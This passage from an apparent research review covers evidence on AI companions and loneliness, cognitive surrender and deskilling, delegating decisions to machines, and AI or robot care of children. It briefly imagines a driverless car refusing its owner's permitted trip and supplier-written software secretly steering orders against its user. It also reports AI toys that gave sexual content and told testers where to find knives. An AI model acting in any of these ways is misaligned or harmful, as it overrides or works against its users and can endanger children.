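In a later, longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company. People who increased their use also became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation, but their scores on a broader measure of social connection did not fall significantly. This suggests that lonely people turn to chatbots,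 and gives weaker evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with the chatbots spent less time with people in person and had slightly lower well-being. But the researchers compared chatbot use and time with people at the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first.

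Experiments can separate cause from effect by giving people a chatbot or taking one away. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot worked no better than the diary. De Freitas objects that the paired students had briefly met face to face, which may have helped. His own experiments found that an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while, about as well as talking to a stranger, though the relief did not build up over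 a week of daily use.

In a four-week study by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated warm versions of an AI model 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Yet the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. They made no measurable difference to loneliness, anxiety or depression. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more came to like the AI less while missing it more. Researchers see a much stronger form of this split between liking and wanting in drug addiction.

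In the most informative experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and the rest for one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. They worked about as much as before, and their overall well-being did not change. The result suggests that AI use can contribute to loneliness and is not only a symptom of it.

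About 84 per cent of the people in this trial used AI mainly to get things done. When they lost access to it, some asked friends, relatives and colleagues their questions instead. The loneliness in this trial therefore probably came from losing small occasions when people need each other, rather than from irresistible entertainment.

### Withdrawal in Japan

Turchin and Denkenberger supported their addiction scenario by citing Japan's *hikikomori*, who stay at home for six months or more and avoid school, work and friends. In a 2022 survey, Japan's Cabinet Office estimated that about 1.46 million people aged 15 to 64, or around 2 per cent of that age group, were *hikikomori*. Its broad definition included people who went out only for a hobby or to a nearby shop.

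Media are unlikely to be the original cause of hikikomori, or prolonged social withdrawal. The psychiatrist Tamaki Saitō popularised the term in a 1998 book, before Japanese homes had broadband or smartphones, and doctors had already been seeing such patients for years. When surveys ask people why they withdrew, they often mention losing a job, trouble at school or illness, and in 2022 many mentioned the pandemic. In an earlier community survey, about half of those who had ever been hikikomori had also had a psychiatric disorder.

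Many *hikikomori* spend long hours online, and studies have linked heavy internet use to withdrawal. Most of these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether the heavy use or the withdrawal came first. The internet could plausibly prolong withdrawal by making life in a bedroom more bearable, though for some people it is also their last contact with anyone outside the family. The more relevant lesson for this scenario may be that people can withdraw for years, whatever the original cause, when somebody else pays for their food and housing.

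### Would people choose the machine?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. He thought we also want to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with reality. If he was right, people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

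In surveys, most people do refuse. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's offer to students, more than four in five turned it down. But people may refuse for other reasons, such as distrusting the machine or preferring the life they already have.

Felipe De Brigard tested this last possibility by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine by mistake, and could either stay or return to their real lives. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. Half of those told that they were really rich artists in Monaco chose to stay, as did 87 per cent of those told that they were really in prison. The groups were small, but if contact with reality mattered to people more than anything else, far more of them should have left. Those who stayed may also have been thinking of their friends and families, whom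 they would lose by leaving.

The reversed question is closer to the dependence scenario than Nozick's is. People are more likely to spend a little more time in virtual worlds each year than to face a single decision about entering a tank. Once these worlds are the life they know, their preference for a familiar life would incline them to stay.

### Is a contented virtual life a loss?

If well-being consists only of pleasant experience, a person who is happier in a virtual world has lost nothing. If it consists of getting what one wants, whether they have lost anything depends on what they want. An AI companion can fulfil a wish for an enjoyable evening, but it can't fulfil a wish to be loved if the software feels nothing, even when the person never notices the difference.

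The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds are real enough for people to live meaningful lives in them. This is convincing for worlds that people share. Two friends who meet every night in an online game have a real friendship, and a team that wins a difficult match has achieved something together. The argument is less convincing for a world in which every other character is software designed to please one customer.

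People can also be unable to stop using a virtual world without being content in it. The people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who liked the AI less but missed it more were not happily choosing a virtual life. A fair test would be whether people still endorse their choice after some time away from the virtual world, when they know what they have been missing.

Withdrawing into virtual worlds would also have different effects if nearly everyone did it. Today, a man who plays games all day relies on other people to run the power station, elect a government and notice if he falls ill. If everyone lived as he does, machines would have to do all of this, and nobody would check their work. People who preferred ordinary life would suffer as well, because shared activities such as choirs need enough people to take part. Such a society might also have too few children.

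The Roman poet Juvenal coined the phrase "bread and circuses" to complain that citizens had lost political influence. They had once chosen generals and officials, he wrote, but now cared only about food and games. People absorbed in virtual worlds would also be unlikely to threaten a revolt, and the threat of revolt helped Omanis get schools and clinics. People in virtual worlds might be content, but they would have lost a means of protecting that contentment.

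### Boredom, self-control and other people

There is good reason to doubt that nearly everyone would withdraw, because people get bored, as they did with the warm chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that 108 of the 439 survey participants they reached again had stopped using Character.AI within about a year. But people who tire of one product often move on to another, as young men did when they switched from television to games, and AI could supply something new every day.

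People also restrict themselves. When Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave American smartphone users a tool for setting daily limits on their apps, participants cut their use of the most tempting ones by about 16 per cent. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause about 31 per cent of social media use. These findings suggest that many people would like to use such products less, and that a simple tool can help them do so. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had given up AI for two weeks said they were still using it less two weeks after the ban ended, although their account records did not clearly differ from the other group's.

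Among the 442 people who answered the final survey, they were also still less lonely. People seem to notice the benefit of real company once they have it again, even if they would not have sought it out. But some of them found that company by asking other people for help instead of AI, which will work only as long as other people know how to help.

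## What happens to people's judgement when machines make the decisions?

People who can ask a machine think less about the answer and often accept it when it is wrong. In experiments, this has happened within minutes. It is less certain that people lose abilities they already had. The best-known evidence comes from 19 Polish doctors, who may have lost some skill or may just have been looking less carefully. There is better evidence that people fail to learn a new skill when a machine does the task for them.

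### How people hand over a decision

People usually hand over a decision in stages. A manager who buys supplies for a company might go through four:

1. **Advice.** Software compares suppliers and recommends one. The manager reads the comparison and decides.
2. **Default.** The software fills in the order, which goes to the recommended supplier unless the manager changes it.
3. **Approval without checking.** The manager clicks "approve" on a hundred orders before lunch without reading them.
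4. **Action without asking.** The software places the orders, and the manager sees a monthly total.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes a similar progression in how people think. In "cognitive offloading", someone uses a machine for part of a problem but keeps reasoning about it. In "cognitive surrender", they adopt the machine's answer as their own without examining it. On "autopilot", they never form a view of their own.

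Each stage can be a sensible step from the one before. Suppose a bad order costs the company $1,000 and the software gets 1 per cent of orders wrong. A careful check takes $5 of the manager's time and catches 80 per cent of mistakes, so it saves $8 an order on average (0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000). If a new version gets only 0.1 per cent of orders wrong, a check saves just 80 cents and the manager should stop checking. The company's average cost from mistakes and checks then falls from $7 an order to $1.

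But after five years without practice, the manager might catch only 20 per cent of mistakes. If an update then made the software wrong 2 per cent of the time, a check would save $4, which is less than the check costs. A manager who had kept the skill would save $16 with the same check. Losing the skill did no harm while the software worked, but it left the company without a check worth paying for when the software got worse.

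The loss of judgement therefore matters only if the machine can fail or its aims can differ from the user's. Hardly anyone suffers from being bad at long division, because calculators are reliable and have no aims of their own. Differing aims can do more damage than random mistakes. For example, a supplier that wrote a company's purchasing software could have it steer orders to the supplier in the cases that managers never check.

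*Cognitive Debt* (2026) models the same idea formally. In the model, each person has some unaided ability and some "cognitive debt", meaning work they produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct themselves. They can work off the debt through deliberate practice. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility that the debt is self-reinforcing among students, because the less they practise, the more they need AI.

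### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly but confidently. People working alone got 46 per cent right. People with the chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was correct and about 32 per cent when it was wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident than people working alone (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of its answers were false.

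In the Wharton study, people followed the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42 per cent of the puzzles where it would have given them one. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time, but that figure covers only the puzzles on which they consulted the chatbot, about half of the total.

The results also partly support using the chatbot. People who had it averaged about 51 per cent, slightly better than people working alone, even though it was wrong about half the time. If they had trusted it to the same degree throughout, it would have had to be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time to do more harm than good.

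Good judgement also includes knowing when not to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked more than 3,000 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They deliberately used an AI model that almost always got these details wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions without the AI and 3 per cent when they could ask it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Leading models often got most of these questions right, so the results show how people treat a fluent answer rather than how often AI misleads them.

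Money changed people's behaviour somewhat. In a further experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded them before every question. People with AI declined 8 per cent of questions instead of 2 per cent, asked for advice less often and got more answers right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that in a later experiment by Shaw and Nave, a small payment and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent. Evidently, some of the people who had accepted wrong answers could have rejected them but had not made the effort.

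People can also learn which machines to trust if they find out whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions with an AI that gave some participants good advice every time and others bad advice every time. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful AI persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the helpful one was no more persuasive.

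People are likely to be worst at judging how much to trust a machine when they learn late, or never, whether its decisions were right. Someone who follows a restaurant recommendation knows the same evening whether it was good. But a patient may not find out for ten years that a doctor missed a growth, and a government may never learn what a different policy would have done.

### Lost skill or less effort?

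To tell lost skill from reduced effort, researchers would have to take the machine away and give people a good reason to try hard. If people still did worse than before, they would have lost some skill. None of the main studies does exactly this, but some come closer than others.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 American adults 15 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12, then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. In a larger experiment with better controls, the gap in problems solved was smaller, at 71 per cent compared with 77, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

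The people with AI probably did worse because they had missed practice that the others got and some had stopped trying, not because they had forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. Giving up did not reduce their pay, which did not depend on correct answers. In the larger experiment, people who had asked the AI for hints did about as well as those who had worked alone. Most of the decline was among people who had asked it for the answers, but they had chosen to use it that way, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

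In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

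Because this was an observational study, something other than AI may have caused the drop. More of the later patients were men, but men have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Doctors who had begun to hurry, or had got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, could correct this once they knew about it. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* quotes the researchers as describing "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour".

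The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before, though both were rare. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, called the study's results "a reassuring signal". So experts' unaided performance may fall after they start using AI, but nobody has shown that they lose the underlying skill.

The clearest evidence of deskilling concerns skills that people never acquired. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half of them could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent difference, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code,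 which programmers need to do when they check a machine's work.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the people who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which don't require people to work out what to ask.

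A 2025 study from MIT attracted far more attention but shows less. Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. They reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain areas, remembered their essays worst and felt least like the authors. When some of these users later wrote without AI, the differences did not disappear completely.

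Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants, but only 18 took part in the final session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided. Stanković and colleagues also point out that weaker connections can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who had no help. People would be expected to struggle to quote an essay they did not fully write. At most, this difficulty suggests that they put in less effort while writing, and the study did not establish that they had become worse writers.

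### Asking a chatbot how to live

Many of the questions people bring to chatbots depend on their values, unlike puzzles and colonoscopies, which have right answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude to rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, would let the AI make moral judgements for them, or would let it make choices that should reflect their own values. In a mild case of the third risk, a user asks, "should I send this now?" In a severe case, they hand over many decisions in different parts of their life.

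Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

Some users had the AI write every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others asked it whether to shower or eat first. The Next Web describes Moot, an app built around this kind of dependence, in which five AI characters debate a user's life choices and vote on them.

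Users rated the risky conversations more highly than average, except when they had acted on the advice and seemed to regret it. A company that trains its AI to please people in the moment may therefore encourage them to hand over more decisions. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people's behaviour had changed or a different mix of people had started leaving ratings.

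The study shows people surrendering judgement, but it can't show whether their ability to judge had declined, because the researchers saw each conversation on its own and did not know how a user had made decisions before. Heavy reliance may also result from other problems. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed marked dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

### Krook's legal guardian

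In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people would lose something important even if machines never failed and always acted in their interest. He assumes that AI will become better than people at a wide range of decisions, so people hand over one choice after another, as in Kaczynski's account. Institutions would also come to prefer the machines' decisions, and people would gradually lose their own ability to decide.

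Krook compares this with a conservatorship, an American legal arrangement in which a judge gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone who can't manage them. His example is the singer Britney Spears, who was under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule while she kept touring. She told the court, "I just want my life back," a complaint that better management of her money would not have resolved.

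The comparison is weaker on consent. A court imposed the conservatorship on Spears, whereas a person who takes a machine's advice can stop taking it. A power of attorney may be a better comparison, because people grant it voluntarily and can cancel it, though only while they are mentally capable. If Krook is right about deskilling, people who hand decisions to machines might keep the right to take them back but no longer be able to make them well.

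His argument also assumes that nothing can make up for a loss of autonomy, but most people do not live by that rule. Airline passengers, for example, give up all control of the plane for a few hours because they want to arrive safely.

### The case for delegation

Delegation can save lives. Krook himself cites insurance data showing that Waymo's driverless cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. If that difference holds up, people who insist on driving put others at risk as well as themselves. Krook responds by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. This is a good objection to letting the car decide which trips are worth the risk, but not to letting it drive, because the owner could still choose the destination, as a taxi passenger does.

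The case in medicine is promising but less settled. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. If a hospital saw both this gain of 8 points and the Polish loss of 6 points, its patients would be better off overall as long as doctors used the AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. But the gain may be overstated. Budzyń and colleagues suggest some doctors in such trials may have done worse without AI because they had got used to having it. It is also uncertain whether finding more adenomas this way prevents deaths.

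Delegation also frees attention for other things. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software took over the sums and let accountants spend more time on tax strategy. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill doesn't necessarily make people less free. People who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost little if they have satellite navigation. The loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their own values.

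People already rely on doctors, maps and calculators that they can't fully check. Steven Shaw said in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that, unlike a human expert, AI covers every subject, is always available and rarely expresses uncertainty. An independent second opinion is also harder to get. A patient can ask another doctor who trained elsewhere, but two chatbots may run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes.

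### Firms and governments in late 2026

Programmers have handed over more decisions to AI than most workers have, and Demirer and colleagues found that their review of AI-written code has become a bottleneck. A company can relieve the bottleneck by hiring more reviewers or checking less, and it may feel pressure to check less if its competitors do. The MIT report on companies that use AI also found workers shifting towards supervision.

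Supervision keeps a person in charge only if that person examines the work. Krook cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who used AI in office jobs, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Companies also need people who can spot errors, a skill junior staff have traditionally learned by doing the work themselves. Entry-level jobs make up a shrinking share of jobs in industries that use AI widely, which could leave fewer people able to check the AI's work.

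Governments use AI to help with drafting and advice, and at least one has given it a formal role. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that British MPs use chatbots to help write speeches. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The decree made Rama himself responsible for the system.

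Courts have begun to ask whether a person who signs off on a decision actually made it. In 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a computer-generated credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Under this ruling, a bank can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt used simple software to identify supposed welfare debts. The software spread each recipient's yearly income evenly across the year and compared it with the income they had reported every two weeks. Where the figures differed, the government could demand money back, often without an official checking the case. The scheme was unlawful, and the government later refunded or cancelled the debts of hundreds of thousands of people. Stopping it took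 years, even though anyone could follow the arithmetic and some staff objected. Staff would have found it harder to explain what was wrong if the scheme had used a model whose reasoning nobody could follow.

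## What would happen to children brought up largely by machines?

No machine has brought up a child, so the best evidence comes from children who lacked steady human care for other reasons. Toddlers in understaffed Romanian orphanages suffered harm that was still measurable in their late teens. Babies who slept away from their parents in Israeli communes were less secure with their mothers. Neither group had a machine that talked to them or responded when they cried, so nobody knows how much a good one would have helped. The evidence on machines as teachers is more encouraging, at least when they make children do the thinking and an adult is nearby.

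### What machines do in late 2026

Bringing up a child involves at least five jobs, and machines now have some part in all of them.

| Job | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical care | Watch the cot, rock the baby, log feeds | Feed, wash, dress and carry |
| Attachment | Chat, play and offer comfort | Act as the person a frightened child runs to |
| Teaching | Explain, set exercises, mark answers | Run the class and keep children working |
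| Discipline | Limit screen time, filter content | Make the rules and enforce them |
| Passing on values | Tell stories, answer moral questions | Set an example and take children into a community |

Machines also advise parents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on American television in December 2025 that he could not imagine working out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT. Earlier generations of new parents would have asked a grandmother or a neighbour many of the same questions.

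Talking toys have reached much younger children. CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* (2026) describes some that run on technology similar to ChatGPT's. In 2025, testers from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, got a bear called Kumma to discuss sex and explain how to light matches. In 2026 they tested seven toys, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two gave sexually explicit answers. One of the two, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places to look for knives around the house. Ulanoff's *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (2026) reports that Amazon began removing many of these products and tightening its checks on 3 December.

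Adults were deliberately testing the toys' limits, so the results don't show how often a child would hear such things. Manufacturers can also fix particular bad answers. But the two toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, which is more worrying for a machine carer because it would talk with a child for years.

Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) objects to AI toys for a different reason, which is that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". A child playing with an ordinary teddy bear has to invent what the bear thinks, but a talking bear does that part of the game for them.

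Many teenagers already choose to use AI companions. In spring 2025 Common Sense Media, an American charity that campaigns for limits on children's use of AI companions, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. It found that 72 per cent had tried one and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person, and a similar share found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. But 80 per cent of users spent more time with friends than with AI companions. These teenagers had human families before they used a chatbot, so their habits are weak evidence about children who would have a chatbot from birth.

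### What a baby needs from a carer

The psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain why babies form deep ties to a few particular people. In *Strange Carers* (2010), Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt distinguish these ties from ordinary friendliness. The child prefers an attachment figure when frightened, knows them from long experience, and would grieve if they disappeared. Above all, the child uses them as a "secure base", exploring from them and returning for comfort. A child can have several attachment figures, but not many, and they aren't interchangeable.

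A child is securely attached when they are confident that their caregiver will be available and will help. Researchers usually measure this with Ainsworth's Strange Situation, in which a parent twice leaves a toddler in an unfamiliar room for up to three minutes and then returns. Secure children may cry, but they calm down once the parent is back. Some insecure children ignore the parent, some cling and can't settle, and others show no consistent way of coping.

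A child's security depends largely on responsive care. The carer has to notice a signal, work out what it means, and do something suitable soon enough for the baby to connect the response with the signal. A rattle doesn't help a baby who is hungry or whose foot is stuck in a blanket. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), therefore distinguish a response that only follows the child's action from one that fits its cause. A doll that giggles whenever a child pats it is only following the action, but a father can respond to the cause if he realises that his daughter is crying over a broken toy because her parents quarrelled last night.

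Children also use their carers' reactions to judge unfamiliar situations. In one experiment the Sharkeys cite, babies reached what looked like a sheer drop, though a clear panel made it safe. They crawled on towards a toy if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked afraid.

### The Bucharest orphanages

In Romanian institutions around 2000, one carer typically looked after about 12 children. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six of these institutions. The researchers drew names from a hat to choose half for placement with foster families, whom they had recruited and trained because the city had almost no foster care. The other half stayed in the institutions unless the authorities moved them.

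McLaughlin, Zeanah and colleagues, in *Attachment security as a mechanism linking foster care placement* (2012), report that 31 of 64 fostered children (48 per cent) were securely attached in the Strange Situation at three and a half, compared with 10 of 62 (16 per cent) in the other group. The effect was much larger in girls (63 against 12 per cent) than in boys (35 against 21 per cent, a difference that could have been chance), and the researchers could not explain why. Girls in foster care also had fewer anxiety disorders and less depression, and much of that benefit seemed to come through their more secure attachments.

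*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined assessments up to the age of 16 to 18. Fostered children scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on IQ tests than the comparison group, were larger, and had milder psychiatric symptoms. These gaps neither grew nor shrank as the children got older. By 18, all but 13 of the comparison group had also moved to families, so the study mostly compares early family care with late family care, and a child who never left institutional care would probably have done worse.

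Timing also mattered. Medical Xpress' *Early foster care boosts quality of institutionalized children's ties to caregivers* (2010) reports that children placed in foster care before age two were much more likely to attach securely. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, a study of Romanian children adopted in Britain, puts the threshold for lasting harm earlier, at six months in an institution. Children who had spent less time there were largely unaffected, while those who had spent longer had more problems at every age. Some of the damage may be treatable. In *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, a later study of the same adoptees, those who had therapy or special teaching as children tended to improve more.

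These children lacked conversation, play and individual attention as well as a steady carer, so we can't tell from the studies which of these a machine would have to supply. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues, 2005) describes a more specific comparison, between two units in the same building at a large institution. One unit had cut the number of carers assigned to each child in a week from 17 to 4, and its children showed significantly fewer signs of attachment disorder than those on the other unit.

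That result could even favour a machine, which can be the same every day and doesn't need to work in shifts. A machine could also talk to each child for hours, which one adult looking after 12 toddlers could not do. The Bucharest evidence is therefore strong evidence against leaving children with almost nobody, but only weak evidence against leaving them with an attentive machine.

### Nights in the children's house

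The kibbutz, an Israeli farming commune, is a milder case. Traditionally, children spent the day with trained carers in a children's house, saw their parents for part of the afternoon and evening, and went back to the children's house to sleep. At night, two women watched over all the children under 12 by intercom from a central room. The job rotated weekly, so around 50 different women might respond to a crying baby.

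By the early 1990s, many kibbutzim had moved children's beds to their parents' homes. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) compared 25 infants who slept at home with 23 who slept in the children's house. In the Strange Situation, 80 per cent of the infants who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48 per cent of those who slept in the children's house. The study did not assign families at random, but the two groups of infants had similar daytime care and temperaments, and their mothers played with them in similar ways.

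The babies in the children's house were safe and well fed, had loving parents, and could make themselves heard by an adult at any hour, but no familiar person came to them at night. This is evidence against relying on a machine that only monitors a child and calls for help, which is roughly what an intercom did. We can infer less about a machine that could comfort the baby itself, if the baby came to know it. With 48 infants, the size of the difference is also uncertain.

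### The argument over robot nannies

Sharkey and Sharkey, researchers at the University of Sheffield, used this kind of evidence to argue against robot carers in 2010. They first noted that children readily bond with machines. When a small humanoid robot spent five months in a day-care centre, toddlers hugged it more than a teddy bear. When a robot failed to answer older children, they decided it was deaf, shy or asleep.

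A parent who sees that a child is content with a robot may stay away longer. The Sharkeys quoted online reviews of a talking Hello Kitty robot, including one from a mother pleased that her son "hardly even talks to me at all", though they could not confirm that the reviews were genuine. They argued that a robot can keep a child safe and amused but can't understand why the child is upset, so its responses are often wrong. They expected a child left almost entirely with a robot to form an insecure attachment at best, and more probably to develop an attachment disorder. They thought occasional use might be no worse than a few hours of television.

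The objection that machines can't grasp the cause of a child's distress is now weaker for children who can talk. One of the childcare robots reviewed could respond to 1,000 words of spoken commands. A current language model can ask a crying four-year-old what happened, remember yesterday's quarrel and suggest a sensible next step. The objection remains strong for babies, who signal with their bodies and need somebody to pick them up.

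Other researchers replied in the same journal. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* (2010), Bryson predicted that companies would sell robots as toys or monitors, never as carers, to avoid legal liability, and that parents would use them much as they use television. Today's talking bears are sold as toys, which fits the first part of her prediction. She added that spending time with machines might benefit some children in ways nobody had looked for.

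Petters and colleagues argued that a child with a part-time robot carer would still attach to the parents. They compared the parent to a doctor who decides on the treatment and the robot to a nurse who carries much of it out. They thought the child's development would depend mainly on how available the parents were, and that a robot could either free them to be more available or give them an excuse to be less so.

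In their reply, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), the Sharkeys noted that nearly all the commentators rejected exclusive care by robots. The Sharkeys had come to think "mission creep" was the more likely danger. Well-meaning parents would start with short sessions and gradually lengthen them because of long working hours.

Full automation would end the long working hours, so parents could spend all day with their children, and a machine that did the laundry would give them even more time. But people don't always use free time this way. Those who worked less in the American cash trial did not measurably do more childcare. Handing over feeding, bathing and dressing would also take away some of a baby's chances to learn to trust someone.

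For some children the alternative to a machine is neglect. The Sharkeys looked for clues in Harry Harlow's 1950s experiments, in which baby monkeys grew up with dummies instead of mothers. Monkeys with a cloth-covered dummy clung to it and explored more bravely when it was there, but they still rocked themselves and behaved abnormally with other monkeys. Those whose dummy swung from the ceiling developed more normally, and those raised with dogs did better still. Partial substitutes for a mother therefore helped, especially livelier ones.

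The Sharkeys accepted that a robot might be better than nothing in a place like the Romanian orphanages, but only as a last resort, because they feared that governments short of money would buy robots instead of hiring staff. That fear is reasonable, but it does not justify denying a lonely child something that helps now, when no extra staff are coming.

### Teaching and discipline

A badly designed AI tutor can do the work that a pupil needs to do. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils practising mathematics. One group had an ordinary chatbot, another had a version that gave hints but not answers, and a third had only books and notes. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more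 practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17 per cent worse on a test taken without it. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

The hints avoided the harm, then, but did not improve learning. Later trials have had better results:

- **Harvard.** Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students learn one topic from a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a lively class. They learned more from the tutor, in less time.
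- **Nigeria.** World Bank researchers tested a six-week after-school programme in which teachers guided pupils in using a chatbot. Scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the comparison group had no extra lessons of any kind.
- **England.** Google and the tutoring company Eedi had an AI model draft messages to 165 secondary pupils, with a human tutor approving each one. Pupils then got 66 per cent of the first problems on the next topic right, compared with 61 per cent for those whom human tutors had taught alone.

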